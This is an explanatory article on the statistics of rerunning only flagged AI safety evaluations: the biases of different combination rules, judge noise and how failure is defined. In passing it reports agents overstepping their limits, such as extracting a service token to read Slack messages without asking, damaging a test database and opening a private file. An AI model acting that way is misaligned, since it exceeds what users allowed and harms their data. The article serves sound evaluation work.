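# Rerunning only flagged AI safety evaluations: how it biases failure rates and how to correct for it

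## Safety evaluations, flags and reruns

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does things it should not do, such as explaining how to build a weapon or deleting files without being asked. The evaluator gives the model a set of prompts or tasks, collects the responses, and has a judge decide which ones count as failures. If the share of failures crosses a threshold, somebody has to act, for example by holding back a release or adding a safeguard. But models do not respond the same way every time, so a bad score may be bad luck, and the natural reaction is to run the test again. Selective rerunning means repeating only the tests whose first result looked bad. Doctors do much the same when they repeat a blood-pressure reading only for patients whose first reading was high.

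A run is one execution of one prompt or task. A judge, which may be a program, a person or another AI model, scores each run as failure or no failure. The glossary in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for run and "grader" for judge. A rerun is a further run of the same prompt under the same conditions. Each prompt has a failure probability, p, which is the chance that any one run of it fails. The evaluation's failure rate is the average of p over all the prompts. The evaluator can't observe this rate directly, but can estimate it from the score, which is the share of runs that failed.

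OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing document released with that model, describes a large evaluation of this sort. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had earlier given to its coding agent, Codex. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, had the new model write a new last turn, and used a monitor to grade the result for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as switching off a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, on 0.063% of the tasks, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. Here and below, a flag is a mark on a prompt that fails, or on a whole evaluation whose score crosses the alarm threshold.

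Different thresholds trigger different responses. When OpenAI judged that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework, it tightened security even for use inside the company. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, describes a milder case in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), in which a model crossed an early-warning threshold for cyber risk without reaching the risk level itself. Some thresholds are not numerical, and the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged OpenAI to make the thresholds in its framework measurable.

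### From first run to rerun

Suppose an evaluation has 200 prompts and is flagged if its failure rate exceeds 5%. In the first run, the judge marks 11 responses as failures, a rate of 5.5%, so the evaluation is flagged. The team reruns all 200 prompts and counts 7 failures, or 3.5%. To report a single result, the team could use the second score and clear the flag, average the two scores to 4.5% and clear it, or keep the flag because one of the scores exceeded the threshold. Each option is a combination rule, which turns the first run and the reruns into one reported result.

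To save resources, the team could also have rerun only the 11 prompts that failed. If 6 of them fail again and the other 5 are dropped from the count, the score becomes 6 out of 200, or 3%. But the 189 prompts that passed the first time have had no second chance to fail. The same asymmetry arises when a team has forty evaluations and repeats only the three that were flagged.

### Why two identical runs differ

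Some of the variation is there by design. A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software gives token i the probability exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens, where T is the temperature, and then draws one token at random using these probabilities. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and as T approaches 0, the probability of drawing the top-scoring token approaches 1. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe how one such draw can affect an agent, which is a model that works in a loop with tools. A slightly different sentence becomes a different search query or code edit, and every later step builds on it.

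Even at temperature 0, a model can give different outputs for the same prompt because of the software that serves it. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified varying batch sizes in September 2025 as the main reason outputs differ at temperature 0. Its fix gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of one small model but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which outputs became less consistent as they grew longer.

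Agents also act on an environment, such as a file system or a live website, and fixing the random seed doesn't stop a webpage from changing or a service from timing out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the infrastructure error rate was 5.8% under strict memory limits, where a momentary spike in memory use could kill the agent's container, and 0.5% with no limits. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates drift with the time of day, but they didn't measure this. A safety test may well count a crash as good behaviour, since the agent can't do any harm after its machine crashes.

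The judge can also add noise. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models and had another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, label each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. For some prompts, the model under test gave byte-identical responses in all five runs at temperature 0, so a consistent judge would have given all five the same label. The judge gave conflicting labels for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a judge's noise rate on one model's responses will hold for another's. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Claude on 89.1% of the responses from these two models.

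Reruns help against all of these, but not against an error whose cause persists from run to run. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists "broken problems" that distort scores, including flaky services and wrong answer keys. A flaky service may well work on the next run, but a wrong answer key will produce the same wrong verdict every time. An error that recurs in every rerun is called a shared error.

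### How far a score moves

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how this variation affects results on a whole benchmark. They built six agents by pairing each of three open-weight models with two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. Each agent attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which involve repairing real faults in software projects, ten times at a standard temperature for its model and ten times at temperature 0, for 60,000 attempts in all. Automated tests decided whether each repair worked, so the spread in results cannot come from an inconsistent AI judge.

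For each of the twelve combinations of agent and temperature, the best of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. DeepSWE-preview on the simpler scaffold averaged 31.4%, but a single run could have given 28.8% or 32.4%. Even at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B on the other scaffold scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. At that setting, the standard deviation of the scores rose for four of the six agents and fell for none, though with ten runs each the rise may be noise.

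In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B began both with the same 93 tokens. At the 94th, one attempt chose to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first then looked inside a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second looked through the whole directory and solved the task.

If N tasks succeed or fail independently, and task i succeeds with probability q_i, the variance of the score is the sum of q_i(1 − q_i) divided by N². If all 500 tasks had the same 31.4% chance of success, the standard deviation of DeepSWE-preview's scores would have been about 2.1 points, but it was 1.0. So many of the tasks are ones the agent nearly always or nearly never solves, and most of the variation in its score comes from the tasks in between.

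Those in-between tasks also make the score depend heavily on what counts as solving a task. With the second scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% in at least one of five attempts and 15.5% in all five.

The evidence above concerns coding ability. The closest evidence on safety comes from Larsen, who ran every harmful request with five random seeds at each temperature. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label across seeds at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1.0. The judge caused some of these changes, and others were only shifts between refusal and partial compliance. Across all twenty combinations of seed and temperature, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, that falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as unsafe and to 11.4% if they count as safe. The models had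 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may be more consistent.

They also fail less often, which makes their failure rates harder to estimate in relative terms. If 500 prompts each have a 1% chance of producing a failure, the expected count is 5, but about 96% of the time the count will be anywhere from 1 to 9. That corresponds to measured rates from 0.2% to 1.8%, a range that is small in percentage points but large relative to the true rate.

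### False alarms and missed failures

Flagging can produce false alarms and missed failures. A false alarm is a final flag on something that does not meet the stated definition of a failure. A missed failure meets the definition but ends without a flag. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 responses, 50 of which meet the definition.

| | Real failure | Not a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
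| Flag | 45 | 38 (false alarms) | 83 |
| No flag | 5 (missed failures) | 912 | 917 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 912 of 950, or 96%. Even at these high rates, 38 of the 83 flags, nearly half, are false, because harmless responses far outnumber harmful ones. The share of false flags rises as failures become rarer. In an evaluation the size of OpenAI's, a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless task in 2,000 would produce about 27 false flags, compared with the 34 flags that Astra actually drew. This is not evidence that OpenAI's flags were false, and the examples it published look like real overreach. In one, the model extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking. But OpenAI reports that grade 4, the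 top of the scale, has only ever been assigned by mistake or in synthetic tests of the monitor.

Rerunning the flagged responses in the table would recheck 83 responses, but the 5 missed failures are among the other 917. The table also classifies every response as either a failure or not, which is harder to justify for a prompt that fails on one run in ten.

### Why teams rerun only flagged results

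The best reason to rerun a flagged evaluation is to avoid acting on a fluke. In the earlier example with 200 prompts and a 5% threshold, suppose every prompt has a 4% chance of failing, so the true failure rate is below the threshold. Chance alone will still produce ten or more failures about 28% of the time. A team that stopped a release every time this happened would stop many releases unnecessarily.

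Repeating every evaluation treats all results alike and reduces the effect of flukes. Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, ran eight models three times on a mathematics benchmark. In 10 of 12 comparisons, a ranking from a single run put at least one pair of models in a different order from the three-run majority, and adding a second run removed about 83% of these inversions. But repeating everything is expensive. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) puts one pass through SWE-bench Verified at about $225, so ten passes cost about $2,250 for a single agent at a single setting, excluding transcript review. Maji (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, treats the choice of which scenarios to rerun as a problem of how best to allocate a fixed budget. With 50 runs, Maji's method found 86% of the failures that a perfectly informed tester could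 have found, weighted by their impact, against 25% for runs spread evenly. That is a strong case for uneven effort when the aim is to find failures rather than to estimate how often they happen.

Evaluators also have limited time. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. OpenAI now makes some alignment evaluations "blocking", meaning that staff cannot use a new model until it has been through them, so every doubtful flag delays their access.

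Rerunning only failures is already a default in ordinary software testing. Datadog's *Auto Test Retries* repeats only failing tests, up to five times each unless the user changes the setting. Cypress' *Re-run optimization* can repeat only the test files that contained a failure, and Cypress is making this the default for new customers. CloudBees, another software company, cites a study in which manually investigating a failed build cost $5.67 and automatically rerunning it cost $0.02. But Nx, which makes build tools, warns that "a passing retry does not clear a failure", since the fault behind an intermittent failure may also occur in real use.

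An evaluation team has the same incentives, but it also publishes a number that people use to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluation reports disclose attempts and retries, which would at least let readers know that reruns happened. Readers would still need to know how rerunning only the evaluations whose results looked bad affects the reported failure rate, and the false alarms and missed failures behind it.

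## What counts as a false alarm when failures are random

When a model's responses vary between runs, a flagged failure can be real even if every rerun passes. Suppose a model is flagged for helping to forge a prescription, then refuses on nine reruns of the same prompt. Each run produces a new response, so the model may really have helped the first time. A model that fails on a prompt 10% of the time will pass nine reruns in a row 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Repeating a pregnancy test is different because the patient's condition doesn't change between tests. If her first test is positive and nine repeats are negative, the first was almost certainly a mistake.

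Whether the first result was a false alarm depends on how the evaluator defined a failure. If a failure is a response that gives the forbidden help, the flag was correct if that response gave it, even if the later ones didn't. If a failure is a prompt whose failure probability exceeds a limit, say 5%, the ten runs can't show whether the flag was correct. The evaluator reran this prompt only because the first run was flagged, so that run isn't a fair sample. The nine clean reruns don't rule out a failure probability above 5%, since even a prompt that fails 28% of the time would pass all nine about once in twenty attempts.

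### Why a flag may not repeat

A flag may come from a real but intermittent failure, a judge that misread a harmless response, or a fault in the test environment. Rerunning the prompt does not separate these causes, because it changes the response, the verdict and the session at once. A judge with sensitivity s and specificity c flags a prompt with failure probability p on a share ps + (1 − p)(1 − c) of its runs. That share is 1% both for a prompt that fails 1% of the time under a perfect judge and for a prompt that never fails under a judge with 99% specificity. An evaluator who only counts flags cannot distinguish these two cases, however many times they rerun the prompt.

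A better check on the judge is to keep the flagged response and score it again. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) sent safety judges the same cases a second and third time, and the judges that were general-purpose language models changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 general prompts, ten times each at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 prompts, while on the other 10, about a third of the pairs of verdicts conflicted. A verdict that changes on rescoring may therefore mean that the response is hard to classify. Larsen similarly found that the labels for Llama 3.1 8B were unstable for 89% of copyright requests and for none of the 15 self-harm requests. The remedy for a borderline response is a clearer definition of failure.

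A verdict that survives rescoring can still be a shared error, so somebody has to read the response and compare it with the definition.

Two results suggest that the model often contributes more variation than the judge. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which is not a safety test, collected three responses to each question and graded each response three times. The variance between responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance between gradings. In Larsen's safety data, 26.8% of prompts changed label across runs, and 17.5% still did after Larsen kept only the responses on which two judges agreed. That filter may also remove real changes in the model's behaviour, so the drop can't be attributed to judge noise alone. Judge errors still make up more of the flags when real failures are rare.

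Environment faults are harder to classify. Suppose an agent's assigned folder fails to load, and the agent searches elsewhere and opens a private file. On the rerun, the folder loads and the agent behaves well. This suggests the fault was temporary, but the agent did open the file, and real users' folders sometimes fail to load too. The evaluator has to decide whether the definition of failure covers what an agent does when its tools break.

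Such faults take work to find. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built AI scanners that check agents' transcripts for problems such as missing software and broken services. A scanner using GPT-5.4 caught an estimated 74% of the tool failures that human reviewers confirmed, and one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 17%, though both figures are rough because there were few confirmed cases. Commands fail frequently in ordinary agent work, and the scanners often lacked the context needed to identify which failures the benchmark's designers intended.

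Even a confirmed fault may not explain the result. When Anthropic let its coding agents use up to three times the specified resources, infrastructure errors fell by almost two-thirds, but the success rate didn't detectably change because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Similarly, an agent can misbehave during a faulty session for reasons unrelated to the fault.

### Three measures of failure

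Suppose an evaluation has M prompts, and prompt i has failure probability pᵢ under fixed conditions. An evaluator can summarise the failures in three ways:

- **Failure rate per run:** the average of pᵢ over all M prompts.
- **Share of prompts that fail at least once in N runs:** on average, this equals the mean of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ over all M prompts.
- **Share of prompts above a limit L:** the number of prompts with pᵢ > L, divided by M.

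If a prompt fails each run with probability p, it passes N independent runs with probability (1 − p)ᴺ and fails at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 10%, the chance of at least one failure is 41% in 5 runs and 65% in 10. When p is 1%, it is 5% in 5 runs and 78% in 150. Independence is an approximation, because server conditions can affect several runs together.

The table applies the three measures to three invented models.

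| Model | Failure rate per run | Fail at least once in 10 runs | Fail at least once in 100 runs | Above a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 0% |
| B: a tenth of prompts fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| C: one prompt in a hundred always fails, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

All three models have the same failure rate. Model A looks worst if the evaluator counts prompts that fail at least once, and best if the evaluator applies the 5% limit. A flag that doesn't recur on a rerun is also much more likely to come from A than from C, whose failures repeat on every run.

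The failure rate is the right measure for predicting how many failures users will see. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, multiplies it by the expected number of queries, so a 1% rate means about 1,000 failures in 100,000 queries, provided the test prompts resemble what users ask. This estimate can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. When Broadwater ran 90 prompts 100 times each, Gemma 3n E4B failed on 5.4% of runs if only harmful content counted, and on 19.5% if inadequate refusals counted too. For GPT-OSS-20B, the same change raised the rate only from 1.3% to 1.7%.

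The failure probability p also depends on the sampling settings. In the calibration runs for *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the stress-testing paper, which counted incoherent answers as failures, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8. A rerun at a different temperature therefore estimates a different p.

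The share of prompts that fail at least once means little unless the evaluator also states N, the number of runs per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when run once at temperature 0. After 10,000 runs per request at temperature 1, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the expected number of failures is one a day. A footnote in the paper also gives the chance of at least one failure a day as roughly 1, but 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, with N as the million queries, gives 63%.

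The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, a prompt that never fails still has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 10,000 runs. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can err. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used a version of the same judge to select apparently harmful responses, mostly from attacks designed to break a model's safeguards. Human reviewers rated a substantial share of those responses harmless, so some of the 74% may be judge error.

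The share of prompts above a limit is the hardest of the three to measure, because the evaluator has to estimate p for every prompt. Angell and colleagues found a way to do this with fewer samples when failures are rare. They steered a copy of the model towards harmful answers, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the steered copy. With 500 samples, this method can estimate failure probabilities of about one in 10,000, but it requires access to the model's weights.

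### The same prompts at 5 and 150 runs

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured two of these quantities on a large safety benchmark. They ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, whose risk categories come from regulations and company policies, five times each. In a separate experiment, they ran every prompt another 150 times.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
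|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-response rate, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe-response rate, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Five runs were enough to estimate Qwen's failure rate, but they missed about half of the prompts that failed at some point in the longer experiment. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failure in the first five runs, 790 (16%) failed at least once in the next 150. If every prompt had failed 7.5% of the time, about a third of prompts would have failed at least once in five runs, and nearly all would have in 150. The actual shares were 14% and 27%, so the failures came from a minority of prompts.

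An overall rate can stay steady while individual results change, if the changes offset one another. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated a test of encoded harmful requests and found that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped between runs, but the flips nearly cancelled in the totals. When only the flagged prompts are rerun, verdicts can flip only from flagged to unflagged, so the flips no longer cancel.

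Of the 771 Qwen prompts that failed at least once in the first five runs, 7 never failed in the next 150. For Gemma, it was 8 of 84. Rare but real failures could produce this pattern. A prompt that fails 0.5% of the time has a 2.5% chance of failing at least once in five runs and a 47% chance of then passing 150 in a row, so 600 such prompts would produce about seven cases. Occasional judge mistakes would produce the same pattern, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

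Broadwater and Broadwater checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against a person. One of the two scored 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80.0%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.598. The judge flagged 90 responses as failures, and the human agreed on 73 (81.1%). The human found 96 failures, and the judge had flagged 76.0% of them. These percentages don't carry over to the whole benchmark, because the judge flagged 45% of this sample but a far smaller share of all responses.

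Judge mistakes could explain some of the 790 late failures, but Gemma's results make it less likely that they explain most of them. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000, about 14% of harmless prompts would draw at least one flag in 150 runs, close to the 16% observed for Qwen. Only 3.8% of Gemma's previously clean prompts drew a flag in 150 runs, so if mistakes are spread evenly, the judge wrongly flags at most about one Gemma response in 4,000. At that rate, mistakes would account for less than a quarter of Qwen's late failures. However, Qwen's responses may be harder for the judge to score, as happened with Larsen's judge and an overlapping pair of model families.

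### Whether to dismiss an unrepeated flag

The argument for dismissing the flag in the hard case is that a prompt that really fails would have failed again in nine reruns, so the first result was a measurement error. The argument adds that even if the failure was real, it is too rare to matter.

Nine reruns are too few to claim that a real failure would have recurred. Ruling out a failure probability of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes 59 clean reruns, and ruling out 1% or more takes 299. In Broadwater and Broadwater's data, 764 of Qwen's 771 flagged prompts failed again, but each was run 150 more times.

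The most direct evidence of whether the flag was a measurement error is the flagged response itself. The nine passes are verdicts on other responses. If the first response contains working instructions for forging a prescription, it is harmful even if the model refused in all nine reruns. Reading it also takes less effort than running the prompt nine more times, at least when the response is short.

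Whether a rare failure matters depends on how serious it is and how often people will send similar requests. A 1% failure rate may be tolerable if the failure is a rude reply, but not if it is usable weapon instructions. The estimate of p also applies only to the exact wording tested. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to cause a failure. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5 7B's estimated failure probability was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Although 45% is the most extreme result, users also phrase the same question in many ways.

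If evaluators keep every flag, almost any prompt will count as a failure after enough runs. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model that Angell and colleagues tested, gave at least one harmful answer to 99.5% of the requests. An evaluator can reasonably clear a flag after reading the response and finding it harmless. If failure is defined as p exceeding a set limit, enough clean reruns can also justify clearing the flag, provided the evaluator chose the limit and the number of reruns before seeing the first result.

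## How the combination rule sets the direction of the bias

Suppose an evaluator runs every prompt once, then reruns only the failed prompts, k more times each. Of four simple rules for combining the runs into a failure rate, one is right on average, two give a rate that is too low, and one gives a rate that is too high. The derivations below assume that a prompt's runs are independent given its failure probability p, and that the judge makes no mistakes.

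The example used throughout is an invented evaluation of 1,000 prompts. The model fails 1% of the time on 900 of them and 50% of the time on the other 100, so the true failure rate is 5.9%. On average, the first run produces 59 flags, 9 from the larger group and 50 from the smaller. The evaluator then reruns each flagged prompt five times (k = 5), for a total of 295 reruns. About 125 of them fail, nearly all in the smaller group.

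Real results can be this uneven. Across all settings, Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B fully complied with harmful requests in 5.9% of runs overall, but in 45.9% of runs on the 112 copyright requests. Those requests were about an eighth of the prompts and, by these figures, accounted for nearly all of the full compliance.

### Four rules applied to the same runs

E denotes the average over all prompts, so E[p] is the true failure rate and E[p²] is the average of the squared failure probabilities. In the example, E[p²] is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 0.025.

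The simplest rule is to keep the first result and leave the reruns out of the rate. Each prompt then counts as a failure with probability p, so the expected rate is E[p], or 5.9%. The reruns may still help explain why a prompt failed.

A team might instead replace the first result with the result of a single rerun. A prompt then counts as a failure only if it fails twice in a row, which happens with probability p². The expected rate is E[p²], or 2.5%. This is too low by E[p] − E[p²] = E[p(1 − p)], the chance that a randomly chosen prompt fails the first time and passes the second. The shortfall is zero only if every prompt either always fails or never fails.

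The evaluator has to square the failure rates before averaging them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) makes this point about the chance that an agent succeeds on all of several attempts. The analyst should compute that chance for each task and then average, because applying the formula to the average success rate generally gives a different number. In the example, squaring the average failure rate gives 0.35%, which would lead the evaluator to expect three or four repeat failures from one round of reruns instead of the correct 25.

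Pooling means adding up all the failures and dividing by all the runs. Every prompt gets one first run, which produces p failures on average. With probability p it also gets k reruns, which produce kp failures on average. The expected number of runs per prompt is therefore 1 + kE[p], and the expected number of failures is E[p] + kE[p²]. The pooled rate is about

(E[p] + kE[p²]) / (1 + kE[p]).

In the example, that is about 184 failures in 1,295 runs, or 14.2%. The formula is approximate because it divides one average by another, but with 1,000 prompts the difference is only about 0.02 percentage points. Since E[p²] equals E[p]² + Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of the failure probabilities across prompts, subtracting the true rate leaves an error of

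kVar(p) / (1 + kE[p]).

The error here is 8.3 points. Chance variation in the pooled rate has a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points, so a careful reader of the final number would have no reason to suspect an error this large.

The last rule is to compute a failure rate for each prompt first and then average over the prompts. A prompt that passed its only run scores 0. A prompt that failed has 1 + k runs and scores (1 + kp) / (1 + k) on average. Since this happens with probability p, the expected rate is

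(E[p] + kE[p²]) / (1 + k),

or 3.1% in the example. The top line is the same as for pooling, but the divisor is now 6 runs for every prompt, or 6,000 in all. The evaluator would get the same rate by giving the 941 prompts that passed five imaginary reruns each and assuming that all 4,705 of these passed. On average, about 170 of them would have failed. Adding those to the 184 observed failures gives 354 out of 6,000, which is 5.9%.

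### Why pooling errs high and averaging errs low

Pooling gives too much weight to the prompts that fail most, which in effect makes the evaluation harder. The 100 fragile prompts are 10% of the evaluation, but they receive 250 of the 295 reruns and so account for 27% of all runs.

Statisticians call this problem informative cluster size. A cluster is a group of related observations, such as the runs of one prompt, and its size is informative if size and outcomes are related. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, give the example of a toxicology experiment on pregnant animals. The mothers most sensitive to a poison may have more pups with birth defects and lose more pups before birth, so the worst-affected litters would be the smallest. Pooling the pups would then understate the harm to a typical litter.

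The usual remedy is to weight each observation by the inverse of its cluster's size, which amounts to averaging within each cluster and then across clusters. *Inference on the marginal distribution of clustered data with informative cluster size* (Nevalainen, Datta and Oja, 2018) gives an example in which a cluster's size depends on its underlying mean. The pooled average is biased, and adding more clusters does not remove the bias. Taking only the first observation from each cluster gives the right answer on average, and so does averaging the cluster means, but averaging the means has a lower variance, about 0.057 against 0.100.

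For selective reruns, this remedy turns an overestimate into an underestimate. It works if the observations in a cluster are interchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. But a prompt is rerun only if its first run failed, so the first run in every cluster of six is a failure. Nevalainen and colleagues warn that observations may stop being interchangeable when the outcomes determine the cluster's size. Seaman and colleagues exclude problems in which clusters vary in size because data are missing and the analyst wants to know about the complete clusters. An evaluator estimating the failure rate has this problem because the reruns of the passing prompts are missing.

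The error within a prompt is easiest to see in the fragile group, where the true failure rate is 50%. Half of those prompts pass the first time, so they are not rerun and keep a score of 0%. The other half fail, and after five reruns they average 3.5 failures in 6 runs, or 58%. The reruns correct most of the error in the scores that started at 100% but none of the error in the zeros, so the group's average is 29%.

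*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If a higher first average leads to a larger second sample, the average of all the observations will be too low in expectation, whatever the distribution. In a safety evaluation, a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, so a failure is the higher result. The paper extends earlier work on the "hot stove effect", in which people who avoid something after a bad experience never find out if the experience was unrepresentative. For example, suppose a learner draws two values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws ten more if their average is positive and one more otherwise. The final average is −0.141 in expectation, even though the learner only takes averages.

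The formula for averaging within prompts also agrees with one derived for a different problem in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017). An analyst draws once from each of two sources that return 1 or 0, with means μ₁ and μ₂, then draws again from whichever gave the higher value, or from the first if they tie. The average for the first source is then too low by ½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂. If the second source always returns 1, the analyst draws again from the first only when it also returned 1. This is the same as rerunning a prompt once if it failed, with 1 representing a failure and μ₁ equal to p. The average is then too low by ½p(1 − p), which matches the formula above for k = 1.

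Rerunning only the prompts that passed biases the failure rate in the opposite direction. If an evaluator who distrusted clean results reran only the 941 passing prompts, five times each, and averaged within prompts, the example's rate would come out at 8.7%. Broadwater and Broadwater propose a more targeted version, in which a model trained on the first results picks out the clean prompts most likely to fail later. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 40.8% of the top-ranked tenth failed in the longer test, compared with 16.0% of all the clean prompts. This is an efficient way to find failures, but pooling the extra runs with the original ones would overstate the failure rate, because the riskiest clean prompts would have the most runs.

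### When the weighting or the trigger changes the answer

Two reasonable ways of weighting the same data can give results on opposite sides of a threshold. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave AI agents write access to a simulated company database and compared the database before and after each run to detect damage. In the confirmatory part of the study, damage occurred for five pairs of model and task. Khurdi had committed in advance to a criterion that a single run would miss the problem more than 50% of the time. The miss rate was 57.5% when each pair counted equally and 49.4% when each pair was weighted by its number of damaging runs. The criterion was written as a "pooled" rate over the pairs, which could mean either, and Khurdi disclosed both figures.

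When flags determine where the reruns go, prompts are weighted by their damaging runs. A prompt that fails 50% of the time is fifty times as likely to draw a flag as one that fails 1% of the time, so the prompt behind a typical flag fails much more often than a typical prompt. In the example, the average failure probability is 5.9% across all prompts and 42.5% across flags.

If the reason for repeating a run is unrelated to how it would have been scored, repeating it doesn't cause this bias, because the repeat is as representative as the run it replaces. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how a model's surroundings affect its behaviour, checked for this. About 6% of its samples failed to complete, and another 1% failed at first but succeeded after automatic retries. Such errors could distort the results if, say, a particular action by the model tended to crash the environment. But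 over 95% of them came from external infrastructure and they occurred in bursts, which suggested that most of the affected runs had stopped before the model wrote anything.

For one pair in Khurdi, 9 of 16 runs ended in an error, and in all nine the agent had already damaged the database. Khurdi counted these runs as damage. A team that automatically repeated runs that ended in an error and kept only the completed ones would have discarded 9 of that pair's 10 damaging runs.

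### How much prompts differ

Pooling introduces no bias when all prompts share one failure probability, because it then makes no difference which prompts get the extra runs. If each of the 1,000 prompts failed 5.9% of the time, there would still be 59 flags and 295 reruns, but only about 17 of the reruns would fail. The pooled rate would be 76 out of 1,295, or 5.9%. Averaging within prompts would still be wrong, because it counts the missing reruns as passes.

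The table compares three evaluations with the same true failure rate of 5.9%. As before, k = 5 except where the rule uses a single rerun.

| Spread of failures | Keep first result | Replace with one rerun | Average within prompts | Pool all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 5.9% of the time | 5.9% | 0.35% | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| The example | 5.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 14.2% |
| 59 prompts always fail, the rest never | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 27.3% |

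When failure probabilities vary more across prompts but the overall failure rate stays the same, the error from pooling grows and the errors from the other rules shrink. The error from pooling is proportional to Var(p), while the errors from replacing and from averaging within prompts are proportional to E[p(1 − p)]. These two quantities add up to E[p](1 − E[p]), which depends only on the failure rate. An evaluator who knows only the failure rate therefore can't tell which rule will produce the larger error.

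Repeated runs suggest that prompts usually differ a lot in how likely a model is to fail them. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 coding problems and fitted a curve to the distribution of each model's success probabilities. For every model, the curve put the success probability for most problems near 0 or 1. Coding problems may divide more sharply than safety prompts, because a model that can solve a problem tends to keep solving it.

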